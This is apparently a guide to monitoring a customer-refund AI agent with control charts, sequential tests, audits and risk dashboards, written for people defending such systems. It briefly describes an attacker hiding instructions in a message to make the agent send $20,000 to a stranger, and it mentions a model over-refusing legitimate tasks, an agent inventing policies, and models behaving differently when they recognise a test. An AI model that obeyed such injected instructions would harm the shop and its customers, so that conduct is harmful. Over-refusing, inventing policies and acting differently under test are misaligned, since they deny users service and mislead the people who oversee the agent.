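If each request leads to an abstention with probability $p$, independently of the others, the rate in a week of $n$ requests has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A standard control chart places its limits three standard deviations from the baseline:

$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a baseline rate of 6% and 10,000 requests a week, the standard deviation is 0.24 percentage points, and the limits, three standard deviations either side, are 5.3% and 6.7%. If nothing has changed, about one week in 370 falls outside them. A rate of 8% is more than eight standard deviations above the baseline and is a clear signal.

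With 200 requests a week, the standard deviation is 1.7 points and the upper limit is about 11%. The agent would have to abstain 23 times in a week to raise an alarm, compared with the usual 12. If the true rate rose to 8%, the chance of an alarm in any week would be only about 5%, so the shop would wait about twenty weeks on average for one.

Grouping more requests into each point on a control chart makes false alarms rarer but can delay detection. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) reports both effects for an event that normally affects 1% of patients. With 30 patients per point, the chart gave a false alarm every 840 patients on average and took 150 patients to detect a rise to 3%. With 200 per point, it gave a false alarm every 14,400 patients and took 600 to detect the same rise.

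In very busy systems, by contrast, the usual limits can become so tight that most points fall outside them, as Mohammed, Panesar and colleagues (2013) warn in *Statistical process control charts for attribute data involving very large sample sizes*. The formula allows only for chance within a week, but real rates also vary between weeks because of the weather, the news and what the shop is selling. They recommend methods that include this variation, such as one by David Laney. The simplest approach is to measure how much the rate varied over a stable period and set the limits from that. If the refund agent's weekly rate had a standard deviation of 0.5 points over 20 ordinary weeks, the limits should be 4.5% and 7.5%, and 8% would still be outside.

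These limits show whether a rate has changed, not whether it is acceptable. The University of Minnesota Morris's *P Chart*, a guide to statistical software, distinguishes between limits calculated from past data and limits based on a specified standard. The shop needs both for escalations. A rate of 9.5% might be within normal variation, but the staff can't keep up with a rate above 10%, even if it is within normal variation.

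### Catching small, lasting shifts

A standard chart with these limits judges each week on its own, so five slightly high weeks in a row count for no more than one. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up. For the shop with 200 requests a week, a rate of 6% means 12 abstentions and a rate of 8% means 16. Each week the shop adds the number of abstentions $x_t$ to a running total, subtracts the midpoint of 14, and replaces any negative total with zero:

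$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 14)$$

It raises an alarm when the total reaches 14. (This limit happens to equal the midpoint, but the two numbers have different purposes.) For example:

| Week | Abstentions | Rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 7.5% | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 9.0% | 5 |
| 3 | 13 | 6.5% | 4 |
| 4 | 19 | 9.5% | 9 |
| 5 | 16 | 8.0% | 11 |
| 6 | 17 | 8.5% | 14 |

The CUSUM chart raises an alarm in week 6, although no week came close to the 11% limit. With these settings, both charts give a false alarm for a rise about once every 450 weeks. If the true rate rises to 8%, the CUSUM takes about seven weeks on average to detect it, while the standard chart takes twenty. The last week with a CUSUM total of zero roughly marks when the change began, so the shop can check which releases came out around then.

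The usual version scores each request by how much more likely its outcome is at the higher rate of 8% than at the lower rate of 6%. An abstention adds $\ln(0.08/0.06)$, or 0.288, and any other outcome subtracts about 0.022. In a week of 200 requests, the additions and subtractions cancel out at 13.9 abstentions, so subtracting 14 from the week's count is nearly the same rule.

The shop has to decide in advance which shift to detect. The chart above would take about 24 weeks to detect a rise to 7%, because at that rate the total doesn't tend to go up. It would never detect a fall, which could mean the agent has started to guess, so the shop needs a second chart for that.

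Neuburger and colleagues compared a CUSUM with a standard chart and with a moving average that gives older cases less and less weight. They adjusted all three to give roughly one false alarm per 10,000 patients and calculated how many patients each needed, on average, to detect a rise:

| Rise in rate | Standard chart | Weighted moving average | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1,000 | 990 | 750 |
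| 1% to 3% | 600 | 350 | 320 |
| 10% to 15% | 400 | 400 | 330 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 170 | 70 |
| 50% to 65% | 200 | 250 | 110 |

The CUSUM was fastest throughout. The standard chart in this comparison also raised an alarm for certain runs of high points, such as eight in a row above the baseline, so a chart without those rules would do worse on small shifts. The standard chart is still the easiest to read, and it is good enough for most purposes in a shop with 10,000 requests a week. Many organisations don't have even a standard chart. Neuburger and colleagues cite a review of 1,488 charts used by English hospital boards, which found that only 6% had any limits to show the role of chance.

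### Many indicators and repeated looks

The rate of one false alarm in 370 weeks applies to a single indicator checked weekly. With 20 indicators checked weekly, the shop makes 1,040 checks a year and should expect about three false alarms. If it checks them daily for each of five kinds of order, it makes 36,500 checks a year and should expect about 100. Real alarms would be easy to miss among that many. Alarms also tend to come in groups, since one broken database can raise abstentions, escalations and tool failures on the same day.

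The simplest remedy is to make fewer checks. *State of the AI* describes a hospital that reserves daily checks of its radiology tools mainly for technical failures and reviews usage and data drift weekly. The shop could likewise set daily alarms for forbidden payments and failed tools, and weekly alarms for most other things.

Another option is to widen the limits until the expected number of false alarms is tolerable. A third is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. A manager may want this control, but it is difficult to guarantee for a monitor that never stops. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that if nothing ever changes, every alarm is false. A user who waits for the first alarm will then act on a false one, even if it comes after 10,000 observations.

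An alternative is to divide the acceptable false discovery rate by the expected monitoring time. If the shop can accept a rate of 10% and expects to monitor for 50 weeks before acting on a report, it needs a bound of 0.1/50, or 0.002 per week. The same bound guarantees an average of at least 500 weeks before the first alarm if nothing changes. A stricter guarantee that doesn't loosen with time is possible, but according to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of the field, it requires a threshold that keeps rising, so a change that happens late can take very long to detect.

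Checking a single comparison repeatedly also increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the shop sends half its requests to a new version of the agent, compares the two abstention rates every day, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5%. If the versions abstain equally often, the chance of a false alarm is 5% with one check but about 19% with ten. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and checked the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, while p-values designed for repeated checks kept the false positive rate below 5%.

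*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) proposed always-valid p-values for dashboards that people watch continuously. If there is no real difference, the chance that such a p-value ever falls below 5% is at most 5%, however often someone looks and whenever they decide to stop.

A betting game shows how this can work. Suppose the shop wants to know whether more than 5% of completed refunds are wrong. It starts with an imaginary dollar and audits refunds one at a time. After each wrong refund it multiplies its money by 1.95, and after each correct one by 0.95. If exactly 5% are wrong, the game is fair:

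$$0.05\times1.95+0.95\times0.95=1$$

In a fair or losing game, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The shop can therefore check its total after every refund and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. If 10% of refunds are wrong, the total will reach $20 after about 150 audits on average.

The game is bad at detecting a change that comes late. If 3% of refunds are wrong for the first 100 audits, the dollar typically shrinks to about five cents, and the shop has to win back that loss after the error rate rises. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) uses a version that tops the money back up to a dollar before each bet, much as a CUSUM never falls below zero. But with topping up, a false alarm will come eventually, so the guarantee depends on how long the shop monitors. If the shop raises an alarm at $5,000,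 a false alarm takes at least 5,000 audits on average, and the chance of one within the first 100 audits is at most 100/5,000, or 2%. At an error rate of 10%, reaching $5,000 takes roughly 400 audits.

Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Let Them Peek* that always-valid tests are too cautious for an experiment with a fixed end date, because they allow for looks at the data that will never happen. The researchers, who work at Meta, instead planned daily looks from day 5, with limits for stopping early in either direction. On about 2,000 of the company's online experiments, this cut the average length from 14 days to 8, and false positives stayed close to the 10% target. The study did not include an always-valid method for comparison, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Still, planned looks seem better for comparing two versions of the agent over two weeks, and an always-valid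 test or a CUSUM seems better for monitoring with no end date.

Perini and colleagues also found that results from consecutive days were correlated, partly because the same users kept coming back. Each extra day then adds less information than a day of new users would, and limits that ignore this are too permissive. If $R_{ij}$ is the correlation between days $i$ and $j$, then $t$ days are worth only

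$$\frac{t^2}{\sum_{i,j\le t} R_{ij}}$$

independent days. With a correlation of just 0.1 between every pair of days, 14 days are worth about six.

### Auditing for harm

Abstention and escalation rates are indirect signs of harm. Someone has to check completed requests to measure how many refunds were wrong. Complaints aren't enough, because few customers report a refund they weren't owed. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* describes the same problem in radiology. If AI reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, there is no radiologist's reading to compare with the AI's, and staff report too few incidents to make up for that. The article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal.

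A clean audit is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the shop audits 300 of the 8,100 requests completed in one week and finds no wrong refunds. If the true error rate is $\pi$, the chance of this is $(1-\pi)^{300}$. The highest rate that still gives a 5% chance is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

$$\pi_u = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

The rule of three is a shortcut that divides three by the number of cases checked. Here it gives 3/300, or 1%, so the 8,100 could still include as many as 81 wrong refunds, at a cost of $4,050. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the shop would need 3,000 clean audits. The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 30 of the 300 audited requests were marketplace orders, the limit for those is about 10%. These limits assume that auditors notice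 every error. If they catch only 80% of errors, the 1% limit rises to 1.25%.

A random sample spends most of its effort on routine cases. The shop may prefer to focus on refunds it considers risky, such as large ones. Suppose 500 of the 8,500 requests completed in the baseline week are risky, and the shop audits 150 of these and 150 of the other 8,000:

| Group | Completed | Audited | Wrong | Estimated wrong in the group |
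|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 500 | 150 | 15 (10%) | 50 |
| Other | 8,000 | 150 | 3 (2%) | 160 |
| All | 8,500 | 300 | 18 (6%) | 210 (2.5%) |

The raw error rate of 6% is far too high because the sample contains so many risky cases. Weighting each group by its size gives 2.5%. The audit found 18 errors, while a random sample of 300 would have found about seven, so the audit gives the shop more errors to learn from, but its estimate of the total is less precise. Three errors in 150 are consistent with anywhere from about 30 to 460 wrong refunds in the larger group. If the shop had audited only risky cases, it would have learned nothing about the rest, even with weighting.

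Some errors come to light late. Suppose outside sellers eventually object to 85 wrong refunds from one week. The shop knows of 17 (20%) after one week and 51 (60%) after four. If it plots the errors known today, the most recent weeks will look best. It should instead compare weeks by the errors known a fixed time after each refund, such as seven days, and update the older figures separately.

A shop with few auditors could also audit more when its inputs change. In Cao's method, an unusual set of inputs triggers extra checks, but only the results of those checks can raise an alarm. Cao shows why with a model trained on California data to predict incomes. Inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

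Checks triggered this way can avoid a delay. If the shop audits one request in 100, a change that begins just after an audit goes unchecked for the next 99 requests. With 10,000 requests a week that is less than two hours, but with 200 a week it is more than three days. However, a harmless change can use up the audit budget. In Cao's experiments, such changes caused the trigger to request almost every label. The refund shop should therefore cap the extra audits so that its staff don't spend December checking correct refunds for expensive presents. It should also keep some random audits to catch changes that don't affect the inputs, such as a seller's new returns window.

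### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, the method by Zhang and colleagues that corrects a grader with human labels, adds a rule for when to raise an alarm. It works in five steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, estimate the agent's normal error rate from a sample of cases and calculate an upper bound on it, $U_0$.
2. In each period, have people label a few random cases, and have the grader label those cases and many others.
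3. Use the human labels to correct the grader's error rate.
4. Average the corrected rates for all periods so far, and subtract a margin for chance to get a lower bound, $L_t$.
5. Raise an alarm if $L_t > U_0 + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the increase in errors that the organisation is willing to tolerate.

The correction in step 3 is

$$\hat{R} = \eta\, g_{\text{other}} + (h - \eta\, g_{\text{same}})$$

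where $h$ is the error rate that people find in their sample, $g_{\text{same}}$ is the rate the grader finds in the same sample, and $g_{\text{other}}$ is the rate it finds in the other cases. The number $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the grader. In the earlier example, where $h$ is 5%, $g_{\text{same}}$ is 3.5% and $g_{\text{other}}$ is 3%, the estimate of 4.5% assumes that $\eta$ is 1. It would be 4.75% if $\eta$ were 0.5, and 5% if it were zero, which ignores the grader. On average, all three settings give the right answer, but a good grader makes the estimate less noisy, so the margin in step 4 can be smaller. The method chooses $\eta$ from earlier periods and relies more on the grader when its labels have closely tracked the human ones.

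The lower bound is valid for all periods at once, so the shop can check it as often as it likes. If the average error rate never rises more than $\epsilon$ above normal, the chance that the method ever raises an alarm is below a level the user sets. Zhang and colleagues set this level at a generous 25% in most of their experiments. A shop that wanted 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm when errors really had risen.

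They tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered questions from several benchmarks. Each period had one human label and 15 machine labels. From period 200, the researchers added harder questions that the model got wrong, and its average error rate passed the tolerated level in period 280. The method raised an alarm around period 500, compared with about period 530 when it used only human labels. The grader reduced the delay from about 250 periods to about 220, a useful but modest gain.

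Alarms came earlier with better graders, on average at period 450 with GPT-4.1 and at period 509 with a small grader, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In repeated runs without a harmful change, the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the 15% target throughout. In a separate test on images, a method that used no human labels never raised an alarm, even though the error rate had passed the limit.

Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since monitoring began. Suppose 2% of refunds are wrong for 20 weeks, the rate then jumps to 6%, and the shop tolerates an average of 3%. The average doesn't pass 3% until almost seven weeks after the jump, so even a perfect monitor of that average wouldn't raise an alarm sooner. Zhang and colleagues designed the method to detect lasting deterioration, and a monitor of the current rate would suit a sudden failure better. The shop could restart the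 average after every release, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

The method requires no assumption about how the inputs change. The limit on false alarms holds even with a poor grader, but real alarms can come later than they would with human labels alone, because the corrected estimate can vary over a wider range and so needs a wider margin.

The method needs correct human labels, with at least one in every period, and people and the grader must label random cases from the same source. If the shop's staff labelled mainly refunds that looked risky, the correction would be wrong unless the shop weighted those cases. If human labels arrived late, the shop would have to delay that period's calculation until it had them.

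## How to build a dashboard from risks already identified

An alarm helps only if somebody knows which loss it should prevent and what to do when it goes off. Many organisations haven't settled either point. In a 2026 survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff, 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*). In the same survey, 87% called AI monitoring a priority, but 54% had no clear business outcomes tied to it (IT-Online, *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents*, 2026). The survey comes from Splunk, which sells monitoring software, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

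The shop can build its dashboard by turning each entry in its risk register into a row. The register lists the risks the shop has identified, with their causes, consequences, controls and owners. This gives the dashboard an owner and a purpose, which it could easily lack if the shop built it from whatever numbers were available.

### From a register entry to a row

Take the risk that the refund agent pays for returns that an outside seller refuses to cover. The shop can build the row in nine steps:

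1. Harm: the shop loses about $50 on each such refund.
2. Cause: the seller has shortened its returns window, and the agent's copy of the terms is out of date. An entry that only reads "the agent makes mistakes" would stop here, because it names nothing to look for.
3. Observable precursor: the seller's published terms differ from the agent's copy. This happens before the first wrong refund.
4. Indicator: the number of sellers whose terms differ, and how long each difference has lasted.
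5. Data source: a program that fetches every seller's terms each morning and compares them with the copy.
6. Amber and red levels: amber means that somebody investigates while the agent carries on, and red means that the shop restricts the agent before it knows the full cause. Here, any difference is amber, and one that has lasted 24 hours since the program found it is red.
7. Owner: the marketplace manager, who can change the agent's copy of the terms.
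8. Action: at amber, update the copy. At red, send that seller's refunds to staff.
9. Deadline: 24 hours at amber, one hour at red.

The deadline depends on the size of the loss. In the earlier example, a seller with a shorter returns window caused 50 wrong refunds a week, or about seven a day, at a daily cost of $357. If the shop will accept a loss of $1,000 per incident, it has less than three days to correct the problem after the seller's change. The daily comparison can take one day and the amber deadline another, for a loss of about $714. With a weekly comparison, the shop could lose $2,500 before anybody noticed.

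Finding a data source is often the hardest step. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a report by the non-profit Partnership on AI, finds that current agent frameworks don't consistently generate the records that monitoring needs. If the shop has no source for an indicator, it should keep the row on the dashboard and mark it as unmeasured, so that the risk stays visible.

The action also needs a test, because people may overestimate how fast they can carry it out. Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 260 people by another monitoring vendor, reports that 36% could not disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes. Of the engineering leaders, 62% said they had automated rollbacks or an off switch, compared with 52% of the people who build agents. The refund agent completes about 50 requests an hour, so a fault that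 made half of them wrong would cost about $100 in five minutes and $5,000 in four hours. The shop should time a practice shutdown before it writes "five minutes" in the deadline column.

### Risk appetite sets the level, and noise limits it

Risk appetite is the amount of loss an organisation is willing to accept to achieve its aims. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, use the related term "risk tolerance" for a level of risk that must not be exceeded. They prefer to express it as probability times severity over a period, such as a limit on expected damage per year. Their framework is for companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but the shop can use the same approach.

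Suppose the shop's owner will accept at most $17,000 a week in wrong refunds. At $50 each, that is 340 wrong refunds, or 4% of 8,500 completed requests. The normal rate is 2.5%, which costs about $10,600 a week.

Turning the row red whenever an audit finds an error rate of 4% or more will cause false alarms and miss real increases. Suppose the shop audits 300 random requests a week. If the true error rate is still 2.5%, the audit will find 4% or more by chance in about one week in 13. If the true rate is 4%, the audit will come in below that in nearly half of weeks.

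The number of audits needed to tell the two rates apart is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the normal rate and $p_1$ is the highest acceptable one. The constants 1.645 and 1.282 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of catching the higher rate. With 2.5% and 4%, $n$ is about 1,150, so the shop needs almost four weeks of audits.

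The dashboard can keep a running total for the latest 1,200 audits and turn the row red at 40 errors, or 3.3%. The red level is below the 4% limit because an alarm set at the limit would miss a true rate of 4% about half the time. Amber could begin at 36 errors. Chance alone would trigger amber in about one of every six four-week periods, so the response has to take little work, such as reading the traces of the latest errors.

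Even this rule is slow. After a sudden jump from 2.5% to 4%, the running total typically takes about three weeks to reach 40, and by then the shop has lost about $19,000 more than usual. The shop could audit more, accept more false alarms or tolerate a larger loss. It doesn't have to choose among these for causes that an earlier sign, such as the comparison of sellers' terms, can detect.

### Three worked rows

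The table applies the same steps to three risks of the refund agent.

| | The agent pays a wrong refund | The agent invents a policy | A customer in difficulty cannot reach a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | The shop loses about $50 | The customer relies on a promise the shop never made | The customer goes without money or help they urgently need |
| Cause | Out-of-date seller's terms | The policy lookup finds nothing relevant and the model fills the gap | The agent misses the signs, or the staff queue is too long |
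| Precursor | Published terms differ from the agent's copy | A reply states a rule, but the trace contains no policy text | The customer has asked for a person and nobody has answered |
| Indicator | Sellers whose terms differ; errors in the latest 1,200 audits | Invented rules that staff confirm | Customers in difficulty who have waited over an hour |
| Data source | Daily comparison; random audits | Replies, lookup results, LLM grader, staff | Messages, staff queue, phone and email records |
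| Amber | One seller, or 36 errors | 22 in a week | One customer |
| Red | A difference that has lasted 24 hours, or 40 errors | 30 in a week, or the same invented rule in five replies | Three in a week, or one who has waited a day |
| Owner | Marketplace manager | Policy manager | Head of customer service |
| Action at amber | Update the terms, or read the latest errors | Read the traces and repair the lookup | A supervisor contacts the customer |
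| Action at red | Staff decide that seller's refunds, or all refunds above $50 if audits raised the alarm | Block replies that state a rule without policy text | Send such customers straight to staff |
| Deadline | 24 hours; 1 hour at red | 2 days; 4 hours at red | 1 hour; immediately at red |

Invented policies are hard to count because they are rare. Suppose the agent invents a policy in 20 of 10,000 replies, and the shop's grader catches 90% of those replies but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag about 218 replies, of which only 18 contain an invented policy, so staff would spend most of their checking time on false alarms.

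A simple program can select the replies that state a rule although the agent retrieved no policy text. Suppose it selects 500 replies, which include 16 of the 20 invented rules. If the grader reads only those 500, it flags about 24, 14 of them correctly. Staff have far less to read, but they miss about six invented rules a week instead of two. The shop can accept that if the misses are mostly harmless, but it should still include some of the other 9,500 replies in its random audits. If about 14 confirmed cases a week is normal, chance alone would produce 22 or more in only about one week in 25.

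The row for customers in difficulty counts the people who got no help, rather than showing a percentage, and somebody contacts each of them. Suppose 40 customers a week say something like "I can't buy food until this refund arrives". Each of them is 2.5% of the group, so a percentage would vary a lot from week to week, and a manager could read 95% as a good score even though two people got no help.

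This indicator also has to include customers who asked for a person and gave up, since the escalation rate leaves them out. The shop has to count everyone who asked, then check whether each one has a matching case in the staff queue. The IRS phone lines show why a manager with a containment target shouldn't own this row.

### Pairing a risk with its control

A risk can grow without causing more harm if the controls improve at the same time. Campos and colleagues therefore pair each key risk indicator with a key control indicator (KCI), a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. If the risk indicator reaches a set threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold. In their illustrative example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, its developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

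For any given tolerance, the risk level determines how strong the control must be. The refund agent's large refunds show how this works. Supervisors review $N$ proposed refunds a week, the agent is wrong on a share $e$ of them, each mistake costs $L$ dollars, and supervisors catch a share $c$ of the mistakes. To keep the expected loss below a tolerance $T$, the shop needs

$$N\,e\,L\,(1-c) \le T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c \ge 1-\frac{T}{N\,e\,L}$$

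With 240 refunds a week, a loss of $150 per mistake and a tolerance of $900 a week, the pairs are:

| If the agent's error rate on these refunds reaches | Supervisors must catch at least |
|---|---|
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 20% | 88% |

The shop can estimate the catch rate by planting mistakes, as before. If it plants 40, supervisors would have to stop 36 for the shop to be fairly sure that the true rate is at least 75%.

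Campos and colleagues say that a developer that can't meet the required control threshold must stop development until it can. The shop's equivalent would be to stop using the agent for large refunds and have staff decide them without a proposal from the agent.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses these pairs to judge AI companies' published safety policies, including whether companies justify each pair with a model of the risk. Campos and colleagues concede that such links between capabilities and harm are still hard to quantify. The shop has an easier task because it can count its wrong refunds, while nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to estimate a rate from.

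### Pairing indicators that can improve at each other's expense

Managers can improve many indicators by making something else worse, so the dashboard should place the likely casualty next to each one:

| If this improves | Check this |
|---|---|
| Escalation rate falls | Audited errors, and missed escalations |
| Abstention rate falls | Errors on requests where the agent used to abstain |
| Requests take less time | Repeat contacts about the same order |
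| Supervisors override less | Planted mistakes that they catch |
| Audited errors fall | Abstentions and escalations |

The overall error rate is slow to show the cost of a fall in escalations, as it is with abstentions. Suppose new instructions cut escalations from 900 to 700 a week and the agent completes the other 200 requests itself. The shop saves $800 in staff time, but 16 extra wrong refunds would cancel the saving.

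The change is therefore worth making only if the agent gets fewer than 8% of those 200 requests wrong. The shop can estimate this error rate by replaying old escalations under the new instructions, and the dashboard should show the estimate beside the escalation rate.

### What an alarm should set off

IMDA recommends that organisations decide the level of intervention for each type of alert. Lower-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while higher-priority ones may require the agent to stop until a human has assessed the case. For a catastrophic malfunction, IMDA suggests terminating the agent and using a fallback. Alerts can come from fixed thresholds (such as a limit on repeated tool calls within a set time), software that looks for unusual behaviour, or other agents that monitor the first one.

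For example, the shop could put an unusually long reply on the list for Monday's review. It could pause a request after three payment calls on the same order within a minute. If payments go to an account that doesn't belong to the customer, the shop could shut off the payment tool for everyone and have staff handle refunds until an engineer finds the fault.

Detectors make too many mistakes for the shop to pause the agent at every alert, though that would be simpler. The step-by-step monitors that Dubey tested caught 71% of failures when set to raise a false alarm on 5% of healthy runs. If the refund agent failed on 200 of its 10,000 requests, such a monitor would catch 142 failures and interrupt 490 requests that were going well. Pausing all 632 requests might still save money, since it would cost about $3,160 at $5 each, while the 142 failures would cost $7,100. But handling them would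 take staff 126 hours, and they have only 20 hours to spare. The shop could instead pause only the flagged requests in which the agent is about to pay.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025, offers a way to choose where such pauses belong. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or hands over to a human. The need for it depends on three factors:

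- stakes: how serious the consequences of a failure could be
- reversibility: how easily somebody can undo the action
- affordances: what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing and combining tools or keeping a memory between sessions

This scheme classes both financial transfers and sending messages as irreversible, and a message that could create legal liability as high-stakes. A reply that states an invented policy therefore belongs in the same class as a wrong payment, though a shop would probably think to guard only the payment tool. A weekly count of invented policies detects them only after the replies have been sent, so the shop should also compare each reply with the policy text before the agent sends it.

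The report recommends several layers of checks because no single check catches everything. One can run before a payment, another during the task, and a third across steps, which could catch two $60 refunds on an order that should have gone to a supervisor. The report also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as the agent and that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm its operators.

Override rates, review times and outlying reviewers, which IMDA covers in its advice on human reviewers, belong on the dashboard as control indicators, beside the risks that the reviewers are supposed to control. IMDA also recommends keeping each approval request short and clear, with the level of risk or a confidence score, and training reviewers to recognise common failures such as an agent citing an outdated policy. For high-risk actions, reviewers may have to write a justification before they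 approve or reject, which makes it harder to decide without reading the case.

### Risks that give no warning

Some risks have no useful precursor. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a message to try to get the refund agent to send $20,000 to a stranger's account. The attacker may fail several times first, leaving blocked attempts in the log. But a skilled attacker may succeed with a single message, and the abstention rate, escalation rate and mix of outputs will all look normal until the money has gone.

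A clean history doesn't help much either. If the shop has had no such attack in 52 weeks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three attacks a year, so the true rate could still be high enough to cost $60,000 a year. This limit also assumes attackers won't get better.

The shop should therefore limit the damage in advance. IMDA prefers controls that operate through fixed rules in the system to instructions that ask the model to behave, especially for higher-risk actions. The payment tool could enforce three rules whatever the agent writes:

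- A refund goes only to the account or card that paid for the order.
- All refunds on one order together can't exceed its price.
- Once the total on one order passes $100, a supervisor must approve any further payment.

With the first two rules, an attacker who controls the agent can get back no more than the price of their own order. The third prevents the agent from splitting a large refund to avoid approval.

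IMDA describes a stricter version at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company that uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks and logs any that fall outside it. Payroll is more predictable than a shop's refunds, so the shop would need a wider margin, particularly in December.

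Where a fixed rule would be too blunt, staff can approve the agent's actions instead, but this takes time. At two minutes each, approving all 8,000 of the agent's weekly refunds would take 267 hours, more than the 200 hours the staff have. A supervisor's approval of a refund should also lapse if the amount or the account changes. Similarly, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, can require fresh human approval for a suspicious command even if it resembles one that the user approved before.

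A hard limit still needs a row on the dashboard. Every week, the shop can try to exceed each limit in a test copy of the system and mark the row red if any attempt succeeds. The number of blocked attempts is also useful, though a zero may mean that nobody tried or that the logging has failed. Random audits should continue because limits cover only predicted failures, and Srikumar and Nguyen argue that monitoring is for the unpredicted ones.

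### What the dashboard should look like

The first screen should list risks, because a manager needs to know whether the shop is about to lose money or fail a customer, and a page of 40 charts makes that hard to find. One week might look like this:

| Risk | Latest figure | Plausible range | Status | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund: audits | 34 errors in 1,200 (2.8%) | 2.0% to 3.9% | Green | None |
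| Wrong refund: sellers' terms | 1 seller, for 6 hours | Exact count | Amber | Marketplace manager updates the copy by 16:00 |
| Invented policy | 17 confirmed | 10 to 27 | Green | None |
| Customer in difficulty | No data since Tuesday | Unknown | Grey | Engineer repairs the link to phone records today |
| Payment limits | All tests blocked | Exact count | Green | None |

The ranges keep people from reading too much into a colour. The audit row is green, but the true error rate could be 3.9%, close to the most the owner will accept. The grey row matters as much as an amber one, because many dashboards would show zero unanswered customers if the data stopped arriving, which would look like excellent service.

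Clicking on a risk should open a second screen that splits the figure by kind of order and by the amount at stake. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 210 refunds in one week, 180 small ones averaging $45 and 30 larger ones averaging $80. The loss is $10,500. In a later week it again wrongly pays 210, but 80 are large, and the loss is $12,250. The error rate is the same in both weeks, and only the split shows that mistakes have moved to the expensive orders. Small groups have wide ranges, so the shop should combine several weeks of data before colouring them.

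Each chart should also have a vertical line marking every change to the agent's model, instructions or tools, the refund policy, the website, or the grader. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes trigger a review, and suggests a lighter review for minor changes such as refined prompts and a full governance review for a new model. That seems too lenient on prompts, since a single strict paragraph made Claude Opus 4.7 refuse many legitimate tasks in Liu and colleagues' tests. The shop should replay its fixed set of old requests after every prompt edit, however small.

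Finally, every number should link to the traces behind it. If the dashboard reports 17 invented policies, the policy manager should be able to open all 17 and see what the lookup returned. But only 47% of the builders in Monte Carlo's survey said they could easily trace their systems from end to end when something went wrong. IMDA adds that nobody should be able to delete the records of failures, since an investigation may need them.

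### Testing the dashboard and retiring indicators

A dashboard can look sensible and still miss the incidents it is for. The shop can find out by running its rules on the logs from past incidents, using only the data that was available at the time. Suppose four of the faults in earlier sections had really happened:

| Incident | First signal | Delay | Wrong refunds by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller cuts its returns window | Comparison of terms | Up to 1 day | About 7 |
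| Instalments begin, and the agent abstains on 55% of them | Abstention rate | 1 week | About 54 |
| Instalments begin, and the agent abstains on only 5% | Audited errors | About 2 weeks | About 230 |
| A misplaced decimal point | Comparison of each refund with the order's price | Immediate | None, if the check runs before payment |

In the third incident, abstentions stayed at 6%, so the shop had to wait for random audits to find the errors. It would be better to audit the first 20 completed requests of any new kind. With 30% of instalment refunds wrong, the shop would expect six errors among the 20, and the chance of finding none is below 0.1%. The shop can add this audit to every product launch.

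Replays tend to make a dashboard look better than it is. If the shop adjusts its levels until all four incidents raise an alarm, those incidents can't show that the levels work, so it should set some incidents aside for the final test. Even detecting four out of four new incidents would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 47%. The shop should also replay quiet weeks, because an indicator that turns red every week would detect every incident but couldn't distinguish those weeks from quiet ones.

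Inserted test cases cover failures that haven't happened yet. The shop could send messages from invented customers who describe an urgent need and ask for a person, remove a policy from the test copy to see whether anyone notices if the agent invents rules, or plant a changed set of seller's terms. The test should confirm that the alarm reaches its owner, since it may still be addressed to someone who has left. The invented cases need a hidden label so they can be excluded from the normal rates, and they should read like real messages because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

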